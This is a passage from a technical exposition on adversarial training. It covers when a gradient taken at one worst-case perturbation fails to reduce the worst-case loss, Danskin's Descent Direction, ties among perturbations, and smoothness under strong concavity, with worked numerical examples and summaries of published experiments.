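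If the worst perturbation is unique and its gradient is nonzero, a small enough step against that gradient reduces the worst-case loss. Such a step can also work when several perturbations tie for worst. For example, the linear classifier from the discussion of kinks, with x = (1, 0.05), ε = 0.1 and weights w = (1, 0), has worst perturbations with gradients (−0.260, s), where s lies anywhere between −0.043 and 0.014. The smallest inner product between two of these gradients is 0.260² − 0.043 × 0.014, or about 0.067. It is positive because the gradients have the same first component, which outweighs the differences in the second. A small enough step against any one of them therefore reduces the worst-case loss, so the corollary's conclusion holds at this kink.

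If the first input is weaker, with x = (0.15, 0.05), only 0.05 of it remains after the attack. The gradients become −0.4875 times (0.05, 0.05 + δ₂), with δ₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. They are (−0.024, 0.024) at δ₂ = −0.1 and (−0.024, −0.073) at δ₂ = 0.1, and the inner product of these two is negative. If the attacker chooses δ₂ = 0.1, a training step with α = 1 moves the weights to about (1.024, 0.073), and the worst-case loss rises from 0.6685 to 0.6696. A different step size would not help, because f is convex here and a convex function that starts to rise along a line keeps rising.

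PGD would often make such a choice. At w₂ = 0 the loss does not depend on δ₂, so the gradient in that coordinate is zero and PGD leaves δ₂ at its random starting value. By the condition above, the resulting step reduces f only if δ₂ lies between −0.067 and 0, which happens one time in three with a uniform random start. Otherwise the step raises the worst-case loss, even though PGD has solved the inner problem exactly.

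### The steepest descent direction

The steepest descent direction is the unit vector along which the worst-case loss f has the most negative slope. Let G be the convex hull of the gradients at the worst-case perturbations, and let p be the shortest vector in G. If p is not zero, the steepest descent direction is −p/‖p‖, and f falls along it at rate ‖p‖.

For any g in G, a point moving from p towards g stays in G, so it cannot become shorter than p. Its squared length initially changes at the rate 2p·(g − p), which therefore cannot be negative, and so p·g ≥ ‖p‖². The loss at every worst-case perturbation thus falls along −p/‖p‖ at a rate of at least ‖p‖. No direction makes the worst-case loss f fall faster than ‖p‖, because p belongs to G and Danskin's formula therefore gives f′(θ; v) ≥ v·p ≥ −‖p‖ for every unit vector v.

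If p is zero, the same inequality gives f′(θ; v) ≥ 0 for every v, so no descent direction exists, as with |θ| at zero.

In the two-perturbation example, the weighted averages of a and b are λa + (1−λ)b = (3λ − 1, 1). The shortest is p = (0, 1), at λ = 1/3, and −p is the direction that lowered both losses. For the classifier with x = (0.15, 0.05), p = (−0.024, 0). A step along −p with α = 1 reduces the loss from 0.6685 to 0.6679 and keeps the second weight at zero, where the loss has a kink.

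### Minimising over perturbations instead

The corollary becomes true if the inner problem is a minimisation. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) studies attacks that alter both the input and the model, so the attacker wants a low value of the same loss in both variables. Let h(θ) be the minimum of ℓ(θ,δ) over S. Danskin's formula then has a minimum over the minimising perturbations in place of the maximum. If g is the gradient at any one of them,

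h′(θ; −g) = the minimum of −g · ∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ) over the minimisers ≤ −‖g‖².

This is an upper bound, which a proof of descent requires. Lowering any one of the losses that attain a minimum lowers the minimum, but a maximum falls only if every loss that attains it falls. With the vectors above, the step −αa changes the two losses to −5α and α, so their minimum falls by 5α while their maximum rises by α.

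### Kinks have no volume, but steps have length

A more serious objection to the counterexamples is that the kinks of f have zero volume, and everywhere else −g is a descent direction or zero. But a descent direction only guarantees that a small enough step reduces f, and near a kink that step may have to be very small.

In the two-perturbation example with θ = (s, t), f(θ) = t + max(2s, −s), and the kink is the line s = 0. At θ = (0.02, 0), the first perturbation is the only worst one, f = 0.04, and a is the true gradient. A step with α = 0.1 leads to (−0.18, −0.1), where the second perturbation is the worst one and f = 0.08. The same calculation for other starting points shows that the step raises f wherever |s| < α/3. This strip has width 2α/3, so a larger learning rate widens it.

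However, a step that raises f need not set training back for long. Start at (0, 0) with α = 0.1 and suppose the attacker breaks the tie in favour of a:

| Step | Gradient used | θ afterwards | f afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | (−0.2, −0.1) | 0.1 |
| 2 | b | (−0.1, −0.2) | −0.1 |
| 3 | b | (0, −0.3) | −0.3 |

Three steps of the same size against p = (0, 1) also end at (0, −0.3). The ordinary method used a once and b twice, the same 1:2 ratio in which they make up p. When a step favours one perturbation too much, the other becomes the worst case and the next step corrects for it.

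This may partly explain why the false corollary caused so few problems. Mądry and colleagues report that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, and they take this as confirmation that the gradients work. But the loss could fall steadily overall even if many individual steps raised f. The reported losses are also those that PGD found, which may be lower than the true maximum. Cevher comments that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter".

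März (2023), in *Robust Optimization for Adversarial Deep Learning*, looks for the explanation in the cosine similarities of parameter gradients on ImageNet, and interprets adversarial training as a form of data augmentation. Cosine similarity is a sensible measure here because, if it is positive between the gradients at two perturbations, a small step against one gradient also reduces the loss at the other perturbation.

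### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues proposed to compute the steepest descent direction instead of relying on one perturbation. They call the method Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. As Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, restate it, an update on a batch of inputs has four steps:

1. Run PGD M times on each input from different starting points, to obtain M perturbations per input.
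2. For each m from 1 to M, compute gₘ, the average over the batch of the θ-gradients at the m-th perturbation of each input.
3. Find nonnegative weights λ₁, …, λ_M with sum 1 that minimise ‖λ₁g₁ + … + λ_M g_M‖².
4. Divide the resulting vector by its length and move θ in the opposite direction.

The third step is a quadratic problem over the simplex, the set of all such weights. It uses only the inner products between the M gradients, so it stays small even for a large network. For a and b, the squared length of λa + (1 − λ)b is 9λ² − 6λ + 2, which is smallest at λ = 1/3.

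Most of the computation goes into the attacks. With a 7-step attack, ordinary adversarial training needs eight gradient computations per input, seven for the attack and one for the parameters. DDi with M = 10 needs eighty, and it must also compare ten gradients, each with one entry per network parameter.

An exact version of DDi would use only perturbations that attain the maximum, so it would behave like ordinary training except at kinks. In practice the M attacks return perturbations with slightly different losses, and DDi treats them all as tied. This can help near a kink. At (0.02, 0) in the example, a step of length 0.1 that uses both perturbations goes straight down and reduces f from 0.04 to −0.06. But far from the kink, the DDi step reduces f by less than it could. At (1, 0) the first perturbation has a loss of 2 and the second has a loss of −1, so the second hardly matters. A step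 of length 0.1 against a would reduce f by about 0.22, while the DDi step reduces it by 0.1.

*Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Latorre Gomez, 2023), the doctoral thesis of the DDi paper's first author, describes the method as the first theoretically correct descent method for adversarial training. The guarantee follows if the convex hull of the M gradients contains the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients at all worst-case perturbations, but M searches may miss a worst-case perturbation that rules out the chosen direction.

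With batches, DDi can raise the worst-case loss even if the attacks find every worst-case perturbation. Suppose two inputs each have tied losses with gradients c = (4, 1) and b = (−1, 1). The first attack finds c's perturbation for one input and b's for the other, and the second attack finds them the other way round. Both batch gradients are then (1.5, 1), so DDi moves along −(1.5, 1) however it weights them. In that direction, the loss with gradient b rises at a rate of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 before normalisation, and so does the worst-case loss of both inputs. The right direction is still (0, −1), but finding it requires different combinations of the perturbations. With M perturbations for each of K inputs, there are M^K combinations, and DDi uses only M of them.

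### How DDi performs

Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD training on a synthetic problem, tracking the robust loss over 50 iterations, and report that DDi finds better directions. They also compared the two methods on CIFAR10, training a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image network) for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. They report that robustness rose more steeply early in training with DDi and was more stable than with PGD. This advantage applies to networks with smooth activation functions and no BatchNorm, a common layer that rescales each unit's outputs by their mean and spread over the batch.

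For networks with ReLU units and BatchNorm, Latorre and colleagues say that PGD training still performs better and that current theory cannot explain why. Both components break the method's assumptions. ReLU units can make the loss non-differentiable in θ even when the perturbation is fixed. With BatchNorm, the loss on one input depends on the perturbations of the other inputs in the batch, so the inner maximisation can no longer be solved separately for each input.

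In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher also shows an experiment that restores BatchNorm, ReLU and momentum to see how each affects DDi. Momentum adds part of the previous updates to the current one, so the step may not follow the descent direction. Cevher suggests, half-jokingly, that more hand-tuning by graduate students could improve the method.

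Raina and colleagues also tried DDi on language classifiers, and the results were discouraging. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews in the Rotten Tomatoes dataset. PGD cannot take small steps between words, so they ran the M attacks on the vectors that represent words inside the model. They tested the trained classifiers with four attacks that change actual words or characters. The table gives the percentage of reviews that each model still classified correctly.

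| Training method | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| PGD | 33.7 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 26.1 |
| DDi | 39.2 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| DDi, attacked after calibration | 31.8 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| PGD with normalised gradients | 39.9 | 58.0 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| PGD with normalised gradients, attacked after calibration | 33.7 | 17.7 | 25.2 | 25.7 |

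DDi appears to make the classifier two to three times as robust against three of the four attacks, largely because the model's very high confidence makes the attacks less effective. Its average confidence was 99.97% on unaltered reviews and 99.91% on attacked ones, compared with 97.1% and 86.0% for the ordinary model. Attacks on text search for the change that most reduces the model's confidence, which is hard to identify when nearly every change leaves it close to 100%. Raina and colleagues therefore divided the model's output scores by a constant to make its confidence realistic, ran the attacks on this calibrated copy, and tested the original model on the resulting adversarial reviews. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared, and the DDi model was less robust than the plain PGD model against all four attacks, though for TextFooler the difference is smaller than the variation between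 runs.

The overconfidence came from the fourth step of DDi, which divides the gradient by its length. Without that division, the DDi model averaged 97.0% confidence on unaltered reviews, much like the ordinary model. Adding the same division to PGD training produced a slightly larger false gain than DDi did. This is plausibly because gradients normally shrink once a model classifies its training data correctly, while normalised steps stay long and keep pushing the scores apart.

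The experiment shows that comparisons between DDi and PGD should apply the same normalisation to both, because otherwise a difference in robust accuracy may be unrelated to the direction of the step. The experiment does not test whether DDi finds descent directions, since Raina and colleagues did not compare the worst-case loss before and after individual steps.

### Tracking several candidates

Jihun Hamm and Yung-Kyun Noh used several perturbations at once before DDi did. Their 2018 method for general min-max problems, K-beam, keeps K candidate maximisers from one update to the next and improves each by gradient ascent. They were concerned that the maximiser can jump when θ changes, so an algorithm that follows a single candidate may stay on a peak that is no longer the highest.

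In the two-perturbation example, an algorithm that never leaves the first perturbation steps in the direction −a every time, and with α = 0.1 the worst-case loss rises to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. An algorithm that keeps both perturbations detects after one step that the second now has the higher loss, and follows the sequence in the earlier table. K-beam updates θ with gradients from the candidates whose losses are close to the highest. It does not compute the shortest combination of these gradients as DDi does, so a single step can still raise f. Standard adversarial training has some protection against staying at one perturbation because it restarts PGD from a random point each time.

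### What survives when the loss is convex

If ℓ is convex in θ for every δ, the gradient g at any worst perturbation is a subgradient of f, so f(z) ≥ f(θ) + g·(z − θ) for every z. This does not make −g a descent direction, as the linear classifier showed. It does guarantee progress of another kind. Let z be a minimiser of f. Expanding the squared distance to z after a step gives

‖θ − αg − z‖² = ‖θ − z‖² − 2α g·(θ − z) + α²‖g‖² ≤ ‖θ − z‖² − 2α[f(θ) − f(z)] + α²‖g‖².

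So the step brings θ closer to every minimiser if α is positive and less than 2[f(θ) − f(z)]/‖g‖², even if it raises f.

Both happen at once if we add a third perturbation to the example, with a loss of −1 for every θ. This leaves f unchanged near θ = (0, 0) but gives it a minimum value of −1, which it attains at z = (0, −1) among other points. The step −0.1a still raises f from 0 to 0.1, but it reduces the distance to z from 1 to 0.92. Since ‖a‖² = 5, any α below 0.4 reduces the distance, by the formula. At α = 0.4 the distance is exactly 1 again, and at α = 0.5 it is 1.12.

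Convergence proofs for convex losses use this inequality and do not require f to decrease at every step. For a deep network the subgradient inequality can fail, and a step against g may then both raise the worst-case loss and move θ further from the best parameters.

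## How often do neural networks have several worst-case perturbations?

The gradient at one worst-case perturbation can give training a bad update direction only if another perturbation has an equal or nearly equal loss and a very different θ-gradient. Repeated attacks on image classifiers find many perturbations of the same input with similar losses. There is much less evidence on whether the θ-gradients at these perturbations conflict.

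### Exact ties, near-ties and lower peaks

Two perturbations tie exactly if both attain the maximum. Such ties can be common without causing kinks, as with cropped image borders. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, plot the worst-case loss of a network with one unit, which computes u = θ·(x+δ) and outputs swish(u) = u/(1+e⁻ᵘ), a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The input is x = (−1, 1), the loss is log(1 + exp(−swish(u))), and S is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.6. Swish is lowest at u ≈ −1.28, so the loss is highest there. At θ = (1.1, −1.1), every δ on the segment from (0.24, −0.6) to (0.6, −0.24) gives this value of u and therefore the worst-case loss of 0.842. Ties also occur at every nearby θ, so they fill a region of parameter space. But the derivative of swish is zero at its minimum, so the θ-gradient of the loss is zero at all the tied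 perturbations, and f is flat in this region.

In a near-tie, one perturbation is the worst by a small gap Δ. Let its θ-gradient be g₁ and let the runner-up's be g₂. A training step of −αg₁ changes the runner-up's loss by about −α g₁·g₂, so the step raises f if

−α g₁·g₂ > Δ.

Whether a gap is small enough to matter depends on the learning rate. If g₁·g₂ = −1, a gap of 0.05 matters at α = 0.1 but not at α = 0.01.

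The loss may also have local maxima over S that are well below the global maximum. These do not affect f near θ, but PGD may stop at one and return the gradient there. This search error can occur even when the worst-case perturbation is unique.

### Restarting the attack

The best-known evidence comes from a 2017 experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They chose five example images from the MNIST and CIFAR10 test sets, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each one, and ran it until the loss levelled off. The final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower in the adversarially trained ones.

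The perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and nearly at right angles to each other. In the MNIST ball, two random points are typically 6.9 apart, and opposite corners are 16.8 apart.

These distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because PGD starts at random points and leaves a pixel at its starting value if the loss does not depend on it. The robust MNIST network probably ignores many pixels. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer uses only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight, so it acts as a threshold on the brightness of individual pixels. Perturbing a pixel has no effect if it is too far below the threshold for any allowed change to reach it, and most of an MNIST image is black. Two attacks could therefore match on every pixel that affects the loss and still end far apart, with exactly the same loss and the same θ-gradient.

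However, ignored pixels cannot be the whole explanation. Along the straight line between two of the maxima, the loss dipped by a constant factor in the middle, though it stayed well above the loss at a random point. The loss would have been constant if the two perturbations had differed only in pixels that the network ignores.

Some random starts lead to stronger perturbations than others. A 40-step attack from one random start left the robust MNIST network with 93.2% accuracy, and trying 20 starts per image reduced this to 90.4%. The extra starts fooled the network on about 280 more of the 10,000 test digits.

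In his seminar talk, Cevher shows a similar measurement under the heading "Optimized perturbations are typically not unique!" Perturbations optimized from different starting points remain clearly separated, while their losses are close together and far above the loss on the unaltered input. This supports the premise of DDi, Latorre and colleagues' method for combining the gradients at several perturbations.

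Both experiments indicate that near-ties in the loss are likely. They cannot establish exact ties, because PGD stops slightly short of each peak and even a narrow cluster of losses has some width. They also cannot show that any of these perturbations is a global maximum. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated maxima with much higher losses may exist, though they think gradient-based attacks would struggle to find them. The distance between two perturbations also does not give the inner product g₁·g₂, which determines whether a near-tie causes a problem.

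### The almost-everywhere argument

There is also a mathematical argument that harmful exact ties are negligible, whatever the experiments find. Suppose that near θ each loss ℓ(θ,δ) changes by at most G times the distance that θ moves, with the same G for every δ. If δ₁ is a worst perturbation at θ₁, then

f(θ₁) − f(θ₂) ≤ ℓ(θ₁,δ₁) − ℓ(θ₂,δ₁) ≤ G‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

Swapping θ₁ and θ₂ gives the same bound on f(θ₂) − f(θ₁), so f is locally Lipschitz. By Rademacher's theorem, f is therefore differentiable except on a set of measure zero. Several perturbations can tie for worst even where f is differentiable, as the swish network shows, but under Danskin's hypotheses, ties between perturbations with different loss gradients in θ occur only on that set of measure zero.

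This does not rule out ties at the start of training, because people choose the initial θ and may not draw all of it at random. Some initialisation schemes, for example, set a network's output weights to zero. The network then gives every class the same probability whatever the input, so all perturbations in S tie. Their θ-gradients generally differ because the hidden units respond differently to each perturbation. This kink is harmless in a ReLU network, because the gradient at each perturbation is the same vector of output errors multiplied by non-negative hidden activations, so no two of these gradients have a negative inner product.

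Minimisation itself is a more important reason to expect kinks. Training lowers the highest loss, often until another perturbation gives an equally high one. This happens, for example, when training pulls a linear classifier's weight to zero. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that, for linear classifiers with three or more classes, setting all weights to zero minimises the worst-case loss once ε is large enough. With all weights at zero, every perturbation gives the same loss.

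A classifier with zero weights is useless, and a large network with an ordinary ε may avoid the problem. If the network fits the training data so well that the loss is near zero under every allowed perturbation, the gradients are usually small too, so any remaining kink is slight. Liu and colleagues cite work in which large models reached almost 0% error on adversarial training examples.

Training can also step across a kink without landing on it, as the earlier example with two perturbations showed. But training minimises an average over many images, so if one image out of 50,000 switches from one worst perturbation to another, the gradient of the average jumps by only 1/50,000 of the jump in that image's gradient. The gradient of the average makes a large jump only if many images switch at the same θ, as they do in a linear classifier when a weight changes sign.

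### How far the gradient can jump

Suppose that moving θ by a distance r changes ∇_θ ℓ by at most Lr, and that moving δ by a distance r changes it by at most Mr, where the norm that defines the ball also measures distances in δ. Liu and colleagues prove that

‖∇f(θ₁) − ∇f(θ₂)‖ ≤ L‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εM.

To see why, let δ₁ and δ₂ be worst perturbations at θ₁ and θ₂. Moving from θ₁ to θ₂ with δ₁ fixed changes the gradient by at most L‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Replacing δ₁ with δ₂ then changes it by at most 2εM, because two points in a ball of radius ε are at most 2ε apart. The 2εM term does not shrink as θ₁ approaches θ₂, so the gradient may jump. The loss θδ, with δ between −ε and ε, attains the bound, since L = 0, M = 1 and the gradient of its maximum over δ jumps from −ε to ε at θ = 0.

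Kanai and colleagues point out that a bound that permits a jump does not prove that one occurs. If the worst perturbation moves at most C times as far as θ does, the right-hand side becomes (L + CM)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ and f is smooth. For a linear classifier and an ℓ2 ball, C is ε divided by the smallest allowed length of the weight vector, so f is smooth as long as that length is bounded away from zero. With an ℓ∞ ball, no such C exists where a weight changes sign, because the worst perturbation jumps to another corner of the ball.

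For nonlinear models, Kanai and colleagues follow a single peak of the loss as θ changes. If the peak is inside the ball and the loss curves downwards by at least c in every direction of δ, the peak moves at most M/c times as far as θ does. They prove a similar result for peaks on the boundary of an ℓ2 ball, but their method fails on the boundary of an ℓ∞ ball because the ℓ∞ norm is not twice differentiable. Following a single peak also cannot rule out harmful ties, because the worst case may switch from one peak to another. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and that such a switch makes f non-smooth even with an ℓ2 ball.

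Two details of their account need correcting. The jumps in PGD come from the sign function. They suggest that PGD's projection is discontinuous, but the projection is clipping, which is continuous. The swish network's loss is smooth in the region discussed above because all the tied gradients are zero. They explain this smoothness using their result for interior peaks, which does not apply because the loss there is flat along a whole segment of tied perturbations and so does not curve downwards in every direction.

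Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, turn the bound of Liu and colleagues into a definition. A function is approximately smooth if its gradient changes by at most L‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + κ, where the constant κ allows for jumps. (They write η for κ.) An ordinary smooth function has κ = 0, and the worst-case loss satisfies the definition with κ = 2εM. From this they derive an inequality which implies that a training step of −αg changes f by at most

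−α‖g‖(‖g‖ − κ) + Lα²‖g‖²/2.

A small enough step thus reduces f whenever the gradient is longer than κ, no matter how many perturbations tie. The same holds near a single θ if κ is the largest jump there. For example, the gradients at the kink of the linear classifier with x = (1, 0.05) differ by at most 0.058 and are all at least 0.26 long, which also explains why every small step succeeded there.

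Xiao and colleagues use approximate smoothness to study the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. They compare two training runs whose datasets differ in one example. In each step of size α, a jump in the gradient can push the two sets of parameters apart by up to ακ. For convex losses, the expected generalisation gap is therefore at most G(κ + 2G/n) times the sum of the step sizes, where n is the number of training examples. With G = 1, n = 50,000 and κ = 0.01, the κ term is 250 times the 2G/n term, and more data would not reduce it.

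They offer this as an explanation of robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. If ℓ were strongly concave in δ, f would be smooth and the κ term would vanish, which they consider inconsistent with the poor generalisation seen in practice. This is only indirect evidence of jumps, since the convex bound does not apply to deep networks.

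### Measurements of the attack and the gradient

Liu and colleagues used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR10 to test how suddenly the attack changes with the parameters. They moved the parameters by the same small distance in two opposite directions, ran PGD at both points, and computed the cosine similarity between the resulting perturbations, averaged over the training set. The perturbations remained very similar along a random line through parameter space, but were much less similar along the line of greatest curvature, where the error on attacked images also rose sharply. They take this to confirm that kinks come from abrupt changes in the attack, but a worst perturbation that moved quickly but continuously would also produce low similarity.

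The high similarity along random lines is hard to reconcile with the restart experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which attacks on the same image produced perturbations nearly at right angles to each other. The results are compatible if both attacks in each of Liu's pairs started from the same random point. Otherwise, strong perturbations varied much less in Liu's networks than in the ones Mądry and colleagues tested in 2017.

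Liu and colleagues also tracked the length of the gradient over the last 2,000 updates. It was almost zero after ordinary training, but with adversarial training it stayed well above zero and increased with ε. Kinks would have this effect, since the gradient of |θ| has length 1 however close θ is to the minimum. Sharp but smooth curvature can have the same effect if the learning rate is too high, and the curvature they measured also increased with ε.

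A reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, which published the paper, objected that the theory does not explain why gradients change so abruptly in ReLU networks. Liu and colleagues agree that ReLU violates their smoothness assumption, but maintain that the bound on gradient changes still grows with ε.

If kinks do obstruct training, smoothing f should help. Kanai and colleagues tried this with EntropySGD, which replaces the loss at θ with a smooth function of the losses at nearby parameters. A ResNet-18's accuracy on attacked test images rose from 48.0% to 49.2% on CIFAR10 and from 53.1% to 59.1% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Training on CIFAR10 was also faster at first, as expected if kinks had been slowing it down. But accuracy on attacked training images was eventually lower than without smoothing, so the gain on test images came from less overfitting, not from a better minimum of f.

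### Language models

For text, the answer depends on what the attacker may change. If the attacker replaces words or characters, S is a finite set of strings. Harmless exact ties are easy to find. For example, a classifier that lowercases its input treats "Good" and "good" as the same word, so the two have the same loss and the same θ-gradient. Near-ties need not be rare either, because a finite S can still be very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker who can choose 20 of them has about 10⁹⁴ possible strings.

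If the attacker instead perturbs the vectors that represent words inside the model, S is usually a ball, as it is for images. Raina and colleagues note that the set of worst-case perturbations can then be infinite in theory, but they do not measure how often there is more than one.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured ties in a current language model, or compared the θ-gradients at its strongest perturbations. A researcher could do so without storing many large gradients. After attacking an input many times, they would take a small training step against the gradient g₁ at the strongest perturbation and recompute the losses at the others. To first order, if the loss at another perturbation rises, its gradient g₂ conflicts with g₁. Dividing the rise by the step size gives −g₁·g₂, the number needed for the near-tie inequality.

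## How wrong is the gradient when the worst case is found only approximately?

A search can come very close to the highest loss and still return a gradient with the wrong sign. For the loss ℓ(θ,δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, the worst perturbation at θ = 0.01 is δ = 1, where the loss is 0.01 and the gradient in θ is 1. At δ = −1 the loss is only 0.02 lower, but the gradient is −1. A step against that gradient increases θ and therefore the worst-case loss |θ|.

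The inner gap η is the maximum loss minus the loss at the perturbation the search finds. In this example, for positive θ, a search with gap at most η can return any δ in S that is at least 1 − η/θ, so the gradient error can be as large as η/θ, up to a ceiling of 2. A better search reduces the error at any fixed θ, but the closer θ is to the kink, the smaller the gap must be to keep the error below a given level.

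If ℓ is convex in θ, the gradient g at the perturbation found still satisfies the subgradient inequality up to the gap η, so f(θ′) ≥ f(θ) − η + g·(θ′ − θ). In the example this becomes |θ′| ≥ −θ′, which is true. The inequality is not guaranteed for a deep network, whose loss is generally not convex in θ.

A poor search can also stop training. Liang and colleagues show this with the one-unit ReLU network ℓ(θ,δ) = max(θδ, 0)², whose worst-case loss is θ². At θ = 1, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, where the loss is 1 and the θ-gradient is 2. But for every δ ≤ 0 in S, the loss is zero, its lowest value, and so are its derivatives in δ and θ. An attack that always starts from the unaltered input, δ = 0, would therefore never move, and θ would stay at 1. An attack with a fresh random start escapes this flat region half the time, so it would only slow training.

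Attacks on real networks also tend to stop early. Liang and colleagues ran two attacks from AutoAttack, a standard package for testing robustness, on 88 CIFAR10 images and 85 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At the default iteration limit, the attacks mostly stopped too soon, and they warn that even limits of 500 and 1,000 iterations can be too low.

### Strong concavity makes the worst-case loss smooth

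Convergence proofs often avoid these failures by assuming that S is convex and that ℓ is strongly concave in δ. This means that for some μ > 0 and all δ and δ′ in S,

ℓ(θ,δ′) ≤ ℓ(θ,δ) + ∇_δ ℓ(θ,δ)·(δ′ − δ) − (μ/2)‖δ′ − δ‖².

Let δ* be a worst perturbation. Moving from δ* towards another point of S cannot raise the loss, so ∇_δ ℓ(θ,δ*)·(δ′ − δ*) ≤ 0. Setting δ = δ* in the definition then gives

ℓ(θ,δ′) ≤ f(θ) − (μ/2)‖δ′ − δ*‖².

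Every other perturbation thus has a lower loss, and the maximiser is unique. By Danskin's theorem, f has a gradient everywhere.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, prove that f is also smooth. As before, moving θ by a distance r changes ∇_θ ℓ by at most Lr, and moving δ by r changes it by at most Mr. Suppose also that moving θ by r changes ∇_δ ℓ by at most Nr. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst perturbations at θ₁ and θ₂. At θ₂, the definition of strong concavity bounds ℓ(θ₂,δ₂) in terms of ℓ(θ₂,δ₁), and the last inequality bounds ℓ(θ₂,δ₁) in terms of ℓ(θ₂,δ₂). Adding the two bounds gives

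μ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖² ≤ ∇_δ ℓ(θ₂,δ₁)·(δ₂ − δ₁).

Since δ₁ is the worst perturbation at θ₁, the product ∇_δ ℓ(θ₁,δ₁)·(δ₂ − δ₁) is not positive, and subtracting it can only increase the right-hand side. So

μ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖² ≤ [∇_δ ℓ(θ₂,δ₁) − ∇_δ ℓ(θ₁,δ₁)]·(δ₂ − δ₁) ≤ N‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖.

The worst perturbation therefore moves at most N/μ times as far as θ does, which makes f smooth, as noted earlier:

‖∇f(θ₁) − ∇f(θ₂)‖ ≤ (L + MN/μ)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

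The loss θδ − (μ/2)δ², with δ between −1 and 1, attains this bound. Here L = 0 and M = N = 1. For μ ≤ 1, the worst-case loss f is θ²/(2μ) when |θ| ≤ μ and |θ| − μ/2 otherwise. This is |θ| with its kink at 0 rounded off. The gradient goes from −1 to 1 over an interval of width 2μ, so f is smooth with constant 1/μ. As μ tends to 0, the rounded part shrinks to a point and the kink returns.

### Charging the adversary for distance

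Strong concavity rarely holds by itself, but a penalty can create it. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the adversary move an input any distance but charge for the move. With a squared-distance charge at price ρ, the inner problem is to find

F(θ) = the maximum of ℓ(θ,δ) − (ρ/2)‖δ‖² over all δ.

Suppose that moving δ by a distance r changes ∇_δ ℓ by at most Kr. The loss then has upward curvature of at most K in δ, and subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature of ρ. If ρ > K, the loss minus the penalty is strongly concave in δ with constant μ = ρ − K.

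The two-input classifier used earlier to illustrate PGD, with θ = (2, −1) and x = (0.5, 0.2), has K = 1.25, so a penalty coefficient of 10 gives μ = 8.75. The best perturbation for the penalised adversary is about (−0.070, 0.035), and F(θ) = 0.398.

Minimising F is a different problem from minimising f, because the charged adversary has no fixed radius. Its perturbation has length ‖∇_δ ℓ‖/ρ, so it moves some inputs further than others. The two problems are related, however. In an ℓ2 ball of radius ε no perturbation costs more than ρε²/2, so

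f(θ) ≤ F(θ) + ρε²/2.

For the classifier with ε = 0.1, this bounds the worst-case loss by 0.448, close to its true value of 0.446. For a deep network, K may be very large, and a penalty above K could then limit the adversary to tiny changes. The bound would still hold for larger ε, but it could be very loose.

Wang and colleagues cite this work to justify assuming strong concavity. The justification does not apply to their training problem, because the strong concavity in the cited work comes from the penalty, and they run PGD over an ordinary ℓ∞ ball with no penalty.

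### From the inner gap to the gradient error

Suppose the search finds a perturbation δ̂ with gap η. Under strong concavity, the loss at δ̂ is at least (μ/2)‖δ̂ − δ*‖² below the maximum, so δ̂ is within √(2η/μ) of δ*. The gradient error is then

‖∇_θ ℓ(θ,δ̂) − ∇f(θ)‖ ≤ M√(2η/μ).

Because of the square root, halving the gradient error requires reducing the gap to a quarter of its size. For the earlier loss θδ − (μ/2)δ² with θ = μ/2, the worst perturbation and the true gradient are both 0.5. The table shows how the bound changes with μ.

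| μ | Bound on the gradient error when η = 0.005 | Gap needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00005 |
| 0.001 | 3.16 | 0.000005 |

At μ = 0.1 the search can return any δ between about 0.18 and 0.82, all of which give a gradient with the right sign. At μ = 0.01 it can return δ = −0.5, which makes training step in the wrong direction. At μ = 0.001 the bound is useless because every gradient in this example lies between −1 and 1, so no error can exceed 2. As μ tends to 0, the bound tends to infinity for any fixed gap.

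### Measuring the search without knowing the maximum

In practice nobody knows the gap, because it depends on the true maximum. Wang and colleagues instead measure how much a linear approximation to the loss could still rise within S. They call the measure the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC:

c(δ̂) = the maximum of (δ − δ̂)·∇_δ ℓ(θ,δ̂) over all δ in S.

For an ℓ∞ ball the maximum is at a corner, which gives the formula

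c(δ̂) = ε‖∇_δ ℓ(θ,δ̂)‖₁ − δ̂·∇_δ ℓ(θ,δ̂).

Computing FOSC requires only the gradient that PGD already computes. FOSC is never negative. It is zero where the gradient is zero, and at any corner where every coordinate of δ̂ has the same sign as the corresponding coordinate of the gradient. Along the PGD path for the two-input classifier, it falls from 0.120 to 0.093, 0.061, 0.022 and then 0 at the worst corner.

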